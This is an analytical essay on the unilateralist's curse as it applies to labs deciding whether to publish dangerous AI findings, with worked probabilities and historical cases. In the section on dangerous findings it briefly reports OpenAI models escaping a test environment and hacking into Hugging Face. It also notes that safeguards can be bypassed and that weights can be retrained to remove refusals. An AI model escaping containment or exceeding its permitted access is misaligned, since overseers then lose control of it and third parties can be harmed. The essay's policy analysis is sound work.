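# The unilateralist's curse in decisions to disclose dangerous AI research

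## The unilateralist's curse and what it means to disclose AI research

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take a harmful step too often when any member can take it alone and each acts on their own estimate of its value. In AI research, the step is usually publication. Suppose five laboratories separately find a technique that would make AI systems considerably more capable and easier to misuse. Each laboratory considers whether publishing it would make the world better off. Four conclude that it would not and stay silent, but the fifth concludes that on balance it would and posts a paper. Anyone can then use the technique, even though four of the five laboratories withheld it.

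The fifth laboratory may have examined the evidence as carefully as the other four and had no selfish motive. All five were estimating the value of release, written V*, which is the true net benefit or harm to everyone of making the finding public. None of them could observe V*, and such estimates vary, with some too high and some too low. Any holder (a person or organisation that has a finding and could release it) can publish alone, so the most favourable estimate determines whether the finding is released, even if the other four laboratories decide to stay silent. The holders may not know that the others exist.

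The fifth laboratory may still have been right to disclose. If V* was positive, the disclosure benefited everyone and the other four laboratories were too cautious. The curse is that, over many such decisions, a group in this position will release harmful findings more often than it should, even though each member is trying to avoid doing so.

Employees at the leading AI companies now have disagreements of this kind. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on the worries of employees at the two companies for the news site Axios in November, drawing on more than two dozen sources. According to *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, a summary of that report by Tom's Hardware, the staff disagree about whether to release the models or keep them for internal use, and some want development to stop at once. Some also fear that executives will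 put profit before safety, so self-interest may well play a part in real decisions. Even without self-interest, people would still disagree about the danger. Management can settle the question within one company, but nobody can settle it between companies. This makes it a unilateralist situation, in which each member of a group can undertake or block something whatever the others think.

### Where the idea comes from

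Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) set out the idea in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. They compared it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overrates an item tends to win it and so to overpay. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) published a revised version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, in the journal *Social Epistemology*. Both versions give a short formula for how the risk grows with the number of holders, and both propose a principle of conformity, under which holders become less likely to act alone by just enough to remove the curse. Bostrom and his co-authors assume that everyone acts for the common good and that individual errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. Under these assumptions the group still makes too many harmful releases,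 even though no individual member is biased towards release.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" begins with a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne variant of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery might help someone build a devastating weapon, but it might also help people develop defences. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One scientist disagrees, for a respectable reason, and mentions the discovery at a conference. The details soon become widely known, even though he never formally published them. Because the case is invented, it can illustrate how the curse works but isn't evidence of how often it occurs.

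Bostrom and colleagues use nuclear weapons as one of their real cases. Until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had decided not to reveal it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked it out for themselves and published it. They thought that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a security elite, and that ending the secrecy was worth the help they might give to other countries that wanted the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues take no position on whether publishing was a mistake. The case complicates decisions about disclosure because the magazine joined the group that knew the secret through its own work, and the four governments had no way to stop that group from growing.

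The case closest to AI research, which Bostrom and colleagues added in 2016, is that of the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments and could release the same information. By Bostrom and colleagues' account, he vowed to tell no one, and others plausibly did the same. Then war broke out, a German bomb looked likely, and he decided that the public interest now favoured speaking. He confided in colleagues and, in the paper's words, "unilaterally triggered" Britain's bomb project.

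Judging by his own recollections, Rotblat was a very reluctant unilateralist. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said that the idea of the bomb came to him in February 1939 and that he tried to put it out of his mind because he thought a pure scientist had no business working on weapons. But he kept worrying that German scientists might have fewer scruples. He argued with himself through the summer, by then in England, and made up his mind only when Poland was invaded. By the end of the year he was running experiments in Liverpool, telling himself that Britain needed the bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. The Independent quotes him recalling that in the first months he feared somebody would build the weapon, but "the thought that I would do it did not occur."

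So the holder who breaks a silence need not be an enthusiast. Rotblat's estimate of V* changed sign because he feared a rival, and the same fear, that somebody less careful will get there first, is a familiar argument for pressing ahead in AI. His estimate later changed again. At Los Alamos in 1944 he saw how enormous an effort the bomb required and began to doubt that Germany could manage it, and when he learned late that year that the Germans had long since given up, he resigned. (His motives may have been less tidy than this. Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, told readers that he had left out personal matters, and the CERN Courier calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than that account.)

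The claim that Rotblat triggered the British project single-handed is harder to accept. Early in the war two other physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote their own memorandum on the bomb at the University of Birmingham, which led to the committee that called for an all-out British effort. Leo Szilard had thought of the chain reaction as early as 1933 and had also tried to keep the idea quiet. Britain would probably have had a bomb project without Rotblat. Independent rediscovery, in which another party reaches the same finding without access to the first party's work, reduces both the difference that any one release makes and the protection that any one holder's silence can offer.

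### Information hazards and dangerous AI research

Rotblat faced an information hazard. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines this as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He excludes false information, though it can also do a lot of damage.

Several of Bostrom's distinctions apply to what a laboratory might release. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a weapon blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a well-prepared developer can work out in detail. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to create a hazard. An attention hazard can arise even from material that is already published, because someone who wants to do harm has many avenues to search, and a publication that singles out the potent ones shortens the search.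 Bostrom adds that clumsy concealment often backfires, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is worth having.

At least five kinds of AI finding can be dangerous, meaning that someone who holds the finding has serious reason to fear grave misuse or accident. A finding can be dangerous in this sense even if V* is not negative.

Training methods that raise capability are perhaps the easiest to overlook, because they look like ordinary progress. A method that produces a stronger model from the same computing power is useful to every laboratory with the hardware, including careless ones, and whoever discovers it cannot foresee what the stronger models will do. Bostrom calls this a development hazard, in which progress in a field brings new capabilities that do harm whether or not a particular enemy is waiting to use them.

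Model weights are the numbers that a training run produces and that determine how a model behaves. They are an especially pure example of a data hazard, because anyone with the weights, suitable hardware and some standard software can run the model where the developer can't see it and retrain it to stop it from refusing requests.

When researchers find a way to defeat a model's safeguards, whom to tell matters more than whether to tell anyone, because developers need the finding to make repairs. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around them, and researchers regularly find ways past both. The same method may work against several companies' products.

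Findings that a model can help with weapons or cyber attacks may not include any method. A test result showing that a model gives real help with a certain kind of attack is mainly an attention hazard, because it tells a would-be attacker which tool to try. But governments and the public have an obvious claim to know it. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* recounts how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI faced a version of this choice about whether to disclose, and it publicly acknowledged the episode.

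Finally, AI tools for designing biological agents are trained on biological data and propose new molecules or organisms. The same tool may help both vaccine makers and weapon makers, and the tool's developer often cannot release it to one group without also releasing it to the other. Whoever holds the research may have to decide separately whether to disclose the tool, its training data and the designs it has produced.

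### The choices between silence and full publication

A holder usually has options between full publication and silence. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes a spectrum from non-disclosure to full publication. Near the non-disclosure end, a laboratory can announce that a result exists without explaining how it got there. This is less cautious than it looks, because proof that the result is possible may be the most valuable thing a competitor could learn. The laboratory can disclose more by publishing the result, with measurements and demonstrations, while withholding the method.

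Another option is to tell only the affected parties. In coordinated disclosure, which is familiar from computer security, the holder first informs those who can reduce the danger, then informs the public after an agreed delay. In staged release, the holder releases a finding or model in steps, to wider groups or in fuller form, and watches the effects of each step before taking the next. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) already discussed whether AI researchers should withhold or delay some findings for security reasons, or share them only with selected organisations that have adequate information security and ethical standards.

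Restraint in disclosing AI research would not be new, because the field already publishes selectively. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) points out that few researchers or laboratories always publish complete working systems. They often leave out the model, data or code needed for a straightforward replication, and they choose which results to publicise and to whom. Commercial secrecy and lack of time presumably explain much of this.

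The curse applies all along this spectrum because the most open choice by any holder sets the level of disclosure for all of them. If four laboratories choose a staged release but a fifth puts everything online, the full research is public. A careful plan at one laboratory therefore offers limited reassurance.

### Why release is hard to undo, and why people release anyway

Publication is close to irreversible because copies are easy to make and nobody knows where they all are. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it or switch it off, but it can't do this to copies that strangers have downloaded. A journal can retract a paper, but its readers will remember what they read. By contrast, someone who withholds research today can normally still publish it next month.

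Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is worse when an action is irreversible. Their clearest example is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported one or two dozen rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The problem is milder when people can undo an action, but doing so still takes resources, and the damage may come before anyone notices.

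Withholding research also does harm that nobody can undo. Defenders who never hear of a weakness lose time they could have used to fix it. Publication lets other researchers repeat the work and find that some alarming results are wrong. It also lets outsiders judge whether the holder's reasons for secrecy are good, which matters because, as Bostrom himself observes, restrictions on information have often served special interests.

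Publication can also warn the public, sometimes without revealing hazardous details. The employees who spoke to Axios described their fears about the unreleased models, and the coverage summarised by IBTimes UK does not explain how to build one. Even so, Representative Greg Casar said that the American people deserved to hear from these employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the next year.

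It is less clear how much defenders gain from full openness in AI. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* concludes that the security benefits are probably weaker than in computer security, where many disclosure customs originated. One plausible reason is that a software company can often fix a flaw with an update, but an AI developer cannot update copies of a model that other people already hold. The paper dates from 2020, well before today's models, and warns against applying lessons from other fields too quickly.

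Withholding does not remove the danger. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company has a point, though it also has an interest in making it. Someone may steal an unreleased model, the model may do damage inside the company, or a competitor may build an equivalent. Estimating V* requires comparing release with these risks, and careful people can differ widely over how likely each one is.

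## How the most optimistic holder decides for everyone

Bostrom and colleagues model this kind of disagreement with a short calculation. N holders have the same finding, and V* is the same whichever of them releases it. Each holder's estimate is V* plus an independent error. Every holder is a naive holder, meaning one who releases whenever their own estimate of V* is positive, without allowing for the other holders.

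Suppose that release would do harm, so that V* is negative. A holder will release only if their error is big enough to lift the estimate above zero. If V* is −1, for instance, the error has to be more than +1. In general it has to be more than −V*, which is a positive number when V* is negative. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x (statisticians call F the cumulative distribution function). Then F(−V*) is the probability that a holder correctly stays silent, and the probability that this holder wrongly releases is

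p = 1 − F(−V*).

The finding stays private only if all N holders stay silent. Because the errors are independent, the probability of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one holder releases is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N,

or, equivalently, 1 − (1 − p)^N.

### The five laboratories again

Bostrom and colleagues put numbers into the formula by assuming that the errors follow a normal bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Overestimates are then as common as underestimates, and about two thirds of estimates fall within one unit of the truth. A V* of −1 means that the harm is about as large as a typical error.

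If the training technique that the five laboratories discovered has a V* of −1, each laboratory has an 84.1% chance of recognising that publication would do harm and a 15.9% chance of mistaking it for a benefit and publishing. The chance that all five recognise the harm is 0.841 to the fifth power, or about 42.2%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 57.8%, compared with 15.9% if only one laboratory had discovered the technique.

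The table gives P for several numbers of holders and several degrees of harm.

| Holders | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 | V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% | 2.7% |

These figures differ slightly from those in the original article, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Bostrom and colleagues write that for a V* of −1 the probability rises quickly, "passing 50% for just four agents". Their formula gives 49.9% for four agents and passes 50% with five.

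P approaches one as the number of holders grows. Bostrom and colleagues prove this in two lines in the 2013 version. If F(−V*) is less than one, multiplying it by itself enough times brings it arbitrarily close to zero. The exception is when errors have a maximum size and the harm exceeds it. Then no holder makes a big enough mistake, and P is zero however many holders there are.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, illustrates the effect of having many holders with a scheme to cool the planet by putting sulphates into the upper atmosphere. Any country could afford this, and probably most cities could too. If each of those cities decided for itself, at least one would almost certainly go ahead, even if most of the world thought it a terrible idea. Armstrong accepts the mathematics but doubts that a lone city would do this, because he expects international negotiation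 to get in the way. The formula leaves out negotiation, so it describes what happens when nothing else restrains the holders.

The table also shows that the danger depends a good deal on how harmful the finding is. Slightly harmful findings nearly always get out, but they do little damage. Findings whose harm is three times the size of a typical error hardly ever get out, since almost everyone can see that they are dangerous. The expected loss is the probability of release multiplied by the harm. It is greatest when V* is about −1 for five holders and about −1.4 for twenty. The curse therefore does the most damage when reasonable people disagree about whether release would do harm at all.

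### Why unbiased errors still favour release

Errors that cancel out on average can still push a group toward publication. Suppose the five laboratories estimate the value of publication at −2.1, −1.6, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.2. The average is −1, which is the true value, but the fifth laboratory publishes because its own estimate is positive.

If the most pessimistic laboratory's estimate dropped to −20, the average would fall a long way, but the outcome would not change. That laboratory was already going to stay silent, and its silence cannot stop another laboratory from publishing. Although the errors are symmetric, their effects are not, because a large enough overestimate by any one laboratory leads to a mistaken release, and no amount of excess caution by the others can offset the harm.

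Biased errors change the figures, but the chance of release still rises with the number of holders. If holders tend to be optimistic, even one of them may well release something harmful, though Bostrom and colleagues point out that this is a separate problem from the curse. If holders tend to be pessimistic, small groups are safer, but this protection weakens as holders are added. For example, if each holder's estimate is typically one unit too low, a finding worth −1 usually looks like −2. A single holder will then release it only 2.3% of the time, but the chance that at least one holder releases it is 36.9% with twenty holders and about 90% with a hundred. For a middling number of holders, pessimism may even balance the curse, though Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this is rare.

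### When release would be good

The same process works very well when the finding is beneficial. Suppose V* is +1. A single holder has a 15.9% chance of underestimating it so badly that they stay silent. The public loses the benefit only if all five holders make this mistake, which has a probability of about one in ten thousand. Bostrom and colleagues give the expected result for a group of naive holders as V* multiplied by the probability that somebody releases. For five holders, this is almost exactly +1 when V* is +1, about the same as a group that knew the truth would get. When V* is −1, it is −0.58, while a group that knew the truth would get zero.

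*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026), a mathematical paper on group search, applies the formula to this happier setting. Several searchers look for a target hidden in one of several boxes, and each has a private clue that points to the right box with probability p. If they all follow their own clues, the probability that at least one of them finds the target is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same expression as before. If they pool their clues and all open the most popular box, they can't do better than this and usually do worse. At least one searcher's clue must have pointed to that box, so independent search would succeed whenever the consensus does. For example, if eight searchers each have a 30% chance of being right, independent search finds the target about 94% of the time. The group's chances fall as more searchers defer to the consensus.

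A wrong guess in that search does no harm, whereas a wrong release may do a great deal. Whether having many independent holders is good therefore depends on the findings they hold. Going from one holder to five raises the chance of releasing a finding worth +1 from 84.1% to nearly 100%, or about 16 percentage points. It raises the chance of releasing a finding worth −1 from 15.9% to 57.8%, or about 42 points. If every finding were worth either +1 or −1, the four extra holders would do more good than harm only if at least 73% of findings were beneficial. In most of science the share is presumably well above that, which would help explain why free publication has served science well, but a field in which harmful findings were common could not rely on it.

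### The winner's curse

The comparison with auctions draws on a result that three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described in 1971, according to Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988). Several companies bid to drill on the same land. The oil is worth the same to all of them, and each company's experts estimate how much there is. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest one tends to win and to overpay. In a milder form of the curse, the winner still profits, but less than its experts had led it to expect.

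Bidders make a mistake when they treat the auctions they win as typical. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, explain that the Atlantic Richfield engineers noticed a pattern of disappointment at the sites their company had won. The company had won the sites its geologists were particularly hopeful about, not a random sample of those it had bid on. Released findings are selected in the same way, since at least one holder viewed each of them favourably.

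An experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson, which Thaler describes, shows how strong this selection can be. They auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students at Boston University. Each jar was worth $8, but the students' average guess was $5.13. Over 48 auctions, the average winning bid was $10.01, so the typical winner lost about $2. The winner was typically too optimistic even though the class as a whole was much too pessimistic.

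Overbidding gets worse with more bidders. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, which Thaler also describes, groups of three to five bidders generally made a profit, though a smaller one than fully rational bidders would have made. Groups of six or seven lost an average of 88 cents per auction, where the theory of rational bidding predicted a profit of $4.68. Bidders in the larger groups bid more aggressively, when they should have been more careful because beating more rivals is stronger evidence of having guessed too high.

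The evidence from real oil auctions is less clear. One analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico found that companies lost money on average, but another of the same sales, using different assumptions about prices and interest, found that they made a profit. Even in the second analysis, 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

Bidders in an auction want a purchase that is good for themselves, while the holders in the model want whatever is good for everyone. An oil company that overpays bears the loss itself and can see it in its accounts, so it has both a reason and an opportunity to learn. A laboratory that wrongly publishes a dangerous technique spreads the loss over everybody, and it may never find out how much harm it did. Most auctions also end with a sale even if every bidder is pessimistic, whereas a finding stays private if every estimate of V* is below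 zero.

Thaler notes that fully rational bidders would avoid the winner's curse by lowering their bids. Holders can similarly set a stricter threshold for release, although working out how much stricter takes some care.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published a mathematical argument that larger groups make better decisions, which seems at first to contradict everything above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. If the members vote independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

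The five laboratories meet these conditions in the worked example. Each has an 84.1% chance of recognising the harm. If they voted and the majority decided, they would wrongly publish only when at least three of them made the same mistake, which has a probability of about 3%. When any one of them can publish alone, the probability is 57.8%. The laboratories, their evidence and their errors are identical in the two calculations, and the only difference is the rule that turns five opinions into one outcome. (How majority voting compares with other rules is a question for the discussion of remedies.)

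Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's theorem, but they describe the theorem in terms of the group's average estimate, while Condorcet's result is about majority votes. The result about averages follows from the law of large numbers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it separately. If estimates are independent, follow the same distribution and are right in expectation, their average converges on the truth as the group grows. This result is more useful for comparison with the curse because the average estimate and the highest estimate are on the same scale.

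With standard normal errors, the average of five estimates typically misses the truth by about 0.45 units, and the average of twenty by about 0.22. The highest estimate gets less accurate as the group grows. It exceeds the truth by an average of 1.16 units in a group of five, 1.54 in a group of ten and 1.87 in a group of twenty. This error grows more slowly in larger groups, so doubling the number of holders from ten to twenty adds only a third of a unit, but it keeps growing. In a unilateralist situation, the highest estimate determines whether the finding is released. Twenty laboratories therefore release harmful findings more often than five if any one of them can publish, even though they know more between them.

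In these simple forms, both the theorem and the curse depend on holders' errors being independent. When holders share the same evidence and assumptions, their errors are likely to be correlated, which weakens both results.

### The unilateral veto

The problem is reversed under a unilateral veto, where any one member of a group can block a step and the most pessimistic estimate decides. Suppose the five laboratories discover the technique together and agree that none will publish it without the consent of all. If V* is +1, each has a 15.9% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do harm, and the probability that at least one of them blocks it is 57.8%, the same as in the original example with the signs changed. Under the agreement, the public would miss out on a beneficial finding more often than not.

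However, the veto almost always prevents the release of harmful findings. If V* is −1, publication would require all five to overestimate it enough to favour publishing, which has a probability of about one in ten thousand. Requiring unanimous consent therefore replaces frequent wrongful releases with frequent wrongful withholding, and which is worse depends on what the group expects to find.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the veto with a Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world will weep for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld. Their political example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Many vetoes reflect national interest, but governments often defend them by appealing to the common good. When the United States vetoed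 a resolution on Israeli settlements in 2011, for example, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks. Treaties that every signatory must ratify have the same weakness.

The appropriate correction also depends on what kind of power the actors hold. Armstrong notes that actors who can each start a project should lower their estimates of its benefit, while actors who can each block one should raise theirs. "Be more cautious" is therefore wrong as a general lesson, because someone with a veto who follows it will add to the error.

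In ordinary disclosure decisions, no holder has a veto over the others. People have to create one, for instance through a contract that requires every partner's consent or a review in which any reviewer can stop a paper. Institutions that try to prevent the curse this way can produce the reverse problem, in which a single objector blocks disclosure for everyone.

### What the probability P does and does not measure

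The formula gives the probability that somebody releases a finding with a given value of V*. In the main example, a finding worth −1 has a 57.8% chance of being released. This is not the probability that a released finding is harmful, which also depends on how common harmful findings are.

Suppose again that every finding is worth either +1 or −1 and that five naive holders have each finding. If one finding in ten is harmful, about 6% of the released findings will be harmful. The figure rises to 37% if half are harmful and to 84% if nine in ten are. In all three cases, the probability P that a harmful finding is released is 57.8%. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument and believe either that nearly everything AI laboratories publish is beneficial or that nearly all of it is harmful.

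For the same reason, the formula cannot show that the fifth laboratory was wrong. When it publishes and the other four do not, the disagreement is some evidence that its estimate was too high, but the strength of that evidence depends on what everyone had reason to believe about such findings beforehand. A V* of −1 means a harm equal to the standard deviation of the holders' errors. Nobody has measured that standard deviation for decisions about AI research, so the harm cannot be converted into deaths or money. The percentages in the table follow exactly from the assumptions, but none of them is an estimate of the risk that a real laboratory will publish something dangerous.

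## Which of the model's assumptions AI research meets

The 57.8% figure for five laboratories depends on assumptions that AI research only partly meets. Bostrom and colleagues assume that holders err independently, that their number stays the same, that all of them want what is best for everyone, and that a release has the same value whoever makes it. Some departures make a harmful release more likely than the formula implies, and others less likely.

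### Independent errors

AI researchers are likely to make the same mistakes because they read the same papers, move between the same few companies and test their models on the same benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models). If a popular benchmark misses a dangerous ability, every laboratory that relies on it will underestimate the danger.

A shared argument can have the same effect. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and several other teams then published similar models. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe found that those teams relied heavily on ideas from computer security. They argued that attackers would build their own model anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy gave poor protection. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this reasoning suits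 AI, and if they are right, several teams made the same error for the same reason.

If half of the variation in each laboratory's error comes from a source common to all five, such as a misleading benchmark, and half from the laboratory itself, the correlation between any two laboratories' errors is 0.5. Each error can be written as (z + e)/√2, where z is the common part, e is the laboratory's own part, and both follow the standard bell curve. With V* at −1, a laboratory stays silent if its error is no larger than 1, that is, if e is no larger than √2 − z. For any given z, the laboratories' errors are independent, so all five stay silent with probability Φ(√2 − z)^5, where Φ is the function F for the standard bell curve. This probability averages 58.6% over all values of z, so at least one laboratory publishes 41.4% of the time, about as often as with three independent laboratories.

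| Correlation between errors | Harmful release if any one of five can publish | Harmful release if a majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 57.8% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 10.6% |
| 1 (identical) | 15.9% | 15.9% |

When laboratories' errors are correlated, each laboratory is still just as likely to make a mistake, but the mistakes tend to happen together, so there are more occasions when no laboratory makes one. The effect is larger in bigger groups. With twenty laboratories and a correlation of 0.5, the chance of release is 65.4%, compared with 96.8% if their errors were independent.

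The last column shows that when errors are identical, five laboratories are no safer than one under either rule, and consulting a sixth with the same training and benchmarks adds nothing. A vote protects the public because some members see what others miss, and members who make the same errors can't do this. Bostrom and colleagues therefore claim only that majority voting reduces bias when the members' biases are at least partly independent.

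A review panel might benefit from including people from another field. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher with a background in computer security who in 2003 published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. A panel drawn only from his field might well have approved the paper, while locksmiths would probably have stopped it.

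Nobody has measured how strongly AI laboratories' errors about disclosure correlate, so the middle row is an illustration. Holders as a group may also lean towards release. In discussing who should get a vote, Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to take a step only because they judged it a bad idea early on and stopped working towards it. Similarly, a laboratory that thinks a technique too dangerous may never develop it, leaving the technique with laboratories that view it more favourably. If this raises the holders' estimates by half a unit and their errors are otherwise independent, the chance of release for five holders rises from 57.8% to 84.2%.

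### The number of holders grows with time

Bostrom and colleagues treat N, the number of holders, as fixed, but a secret in an active field gains holders through independent rediscovery. Suppose one laboratory finds the training technique today, another finds it every two months, and each decides once, as a naive holder with independent errors. The chance that at least one has published is 57.8% after eight months, when there are five holders, and 82.2% after eighteen months, when there are ten. On average the secret lasts between ten and eleven months. Holders can also change their minds, as Rotblat did, so each has more than one occasion to publish.

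People can now rediscover software flaws very quickly. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April. The shop told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. A staff member explained that once someone finds a flaw with an AI tool, a wave of nearly identical reports follows within days. Anand asks how many others found the flaw and kept quiet. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates how people using the same tools on the same code can each find the same flaw.

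A new training method is harder to find than a software bug, and rivals don't announce when they have rediscovered a method. The best available evidence of how long this takes is the progress of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and controls access. The time open-weight models take to match them gives a rough idea of how long restraint by the leading companies can keep a capability out of general circulation.

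Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It based this on an index that combines many benchmarks, on which the gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber attacks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models of February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack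 by itself, and GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from the previous November. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

Other estimates fall in the same range. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months on offensive cyber tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, was six or seven months behind the closed models on cyber tasks in October. These estimates show no clear trend. Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's cyber estimate shrank. Earlier delays were sometimes much longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, but only four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model with a capable one of their own.

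None of these figures measures how long a particular finding stays secret. An open developer may match a closed model's performance by using another method or by training on the closed model's answers, while another closed company may rediscover the original technique much sooner. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026. Above all, the lag ends only when a developer with a comparable model decides to release it, so the lag reflects willingness to release as well as ability to build, and would lengthen if such developers chose not to release their models.

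### "Someone will publish anyway"

A holder who expects rediscovery may conclude that silence is pointless. The argument has some force, and a little algebra shows how much. Let r be the probability that somebody else will release the finding whatever this holder does, and let d be the value of the public having it that much earlier. The expected value of this holder's release is then

(1 − r) × V* + r × d.

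Suppose V* is −1, a rival release is 90% likely (r = 0.9), and bringing it forward does harm of 0.2 (d = −0.2). The expected value of release is −0.1 − 0.18, or −0.28. The likelihood of a rival release cuts the expected harm by nearly three quarters, but release is still a mistake. If V* and d are both negative, the expected value is negative for every value of r. A likely rival can make a release less harmful, but the holder still needs some other reason to go ahead.

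It becomes a good argument for release when d is positive. This happens when attackers already have the finding and defenders don't, so every month of silence leaves the defenders exposed. It is a weaker but still valid argument when r is close to one and the rival release is imminent, because silence then disadvantages the holder and achieves almost nothing.

The value of a delay depends on how people use it. AISI describes the open-weight lag as time to prepare for defenders who already have access to the best closed systems. Suppose defenders need six months to prepare for a new capability, and it does the same damage each month until they are ready. A four-month delay then prevents two thirds of the damage if they start preparing when the delay begins, but only postpones the damage if nobody tells them to start.

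Laboratories that act on the argument can also cause the release they expect. If V* is −1, each of the five laboratories can work out that at least one of the other four has a 49.9% chance of publishing. If each treats even odds as a reason to publish, all five will. The chance of release then rises from 57.8% to 100%, although no laboratory has changed its estimate of V*.

For this reason Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard what others are likely to publish and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They also reject the excuse that a paper adds only a little to what is already in print, presumably because many small additions make a large one. They do allow researchers to consider whether attackers could discover the finding for themselves, since attackers will not follow the field's rules.

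This rule is sensible for a field whose members reason alike, but it can give the wrong answer in a single case. If a competitor's paper is coming out next week, staying silent delays disclosure by only a week, so the rule will sometimes block a useful publication for very little benefit. A researcher who can name the rival and the date has a much better case for publishing than one who only feels that the field is moving fast. Even a specific rival may no longer be competing, as Rotblat found when he learned that the Germans had given up on the bomb.

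It also matters who could rediscover the finding. A hostile government may be able to rediscover nearly anything, but Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging a release by the most capable adversary alone. The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use the finding but not to have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A release can greatly help criminals in that zone even if a government's own researchers learn nothing new from it.

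### Common aims

In the model, everyone acts for the common good, but in AI research plainly not everyone does. Bostrom and colleagues observe that scientists win honours and prizes by being original and by being first. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, asks whether the reputation a researcher gains from an intriguing result is worth the risk that somebody will turn it into a weapon. Companies also have revenue to consider, and secrecy often protects it. A company that sells access to an AI model has good reason to keep the weights private, whether or not releasing them would benefit the world.

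The formula can include private gain as a term b, which is what the holder expects to gain personally from release, in the same units as V*. The holder then releases when their estimate of V* plus b is above zero. If V* is −1 and b is 0.5 for all five laboratories, the chance of release rises from 57.8% to 84.2%. If they gain from secrecy instead and b is −0.5, the chance falls to 29.2%. Commercial interest in secrecy may therefore have protected the public from some harmful releases, although it is unrelated to public safety and leads laboratories to withhold beneficial findings just as readily.

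If b differs between laboratories and many of them hold the finding, the one that publishes is likely to be one that thought well of the finding, stood to gain a lot from it, or both. An outsider usually can't tell which. If the laboratory would have kept quiet had it known the true V*, it made the kind of error that the curse describes, and a more cautious threshold would have helped. If it would have published anyway, it was pursuing its own interest, and only a change in what it stood to gain or lose would have stopped it. Real cases will often fall between these two, because people who want to publish are inclined to find reasons why publication is safe.

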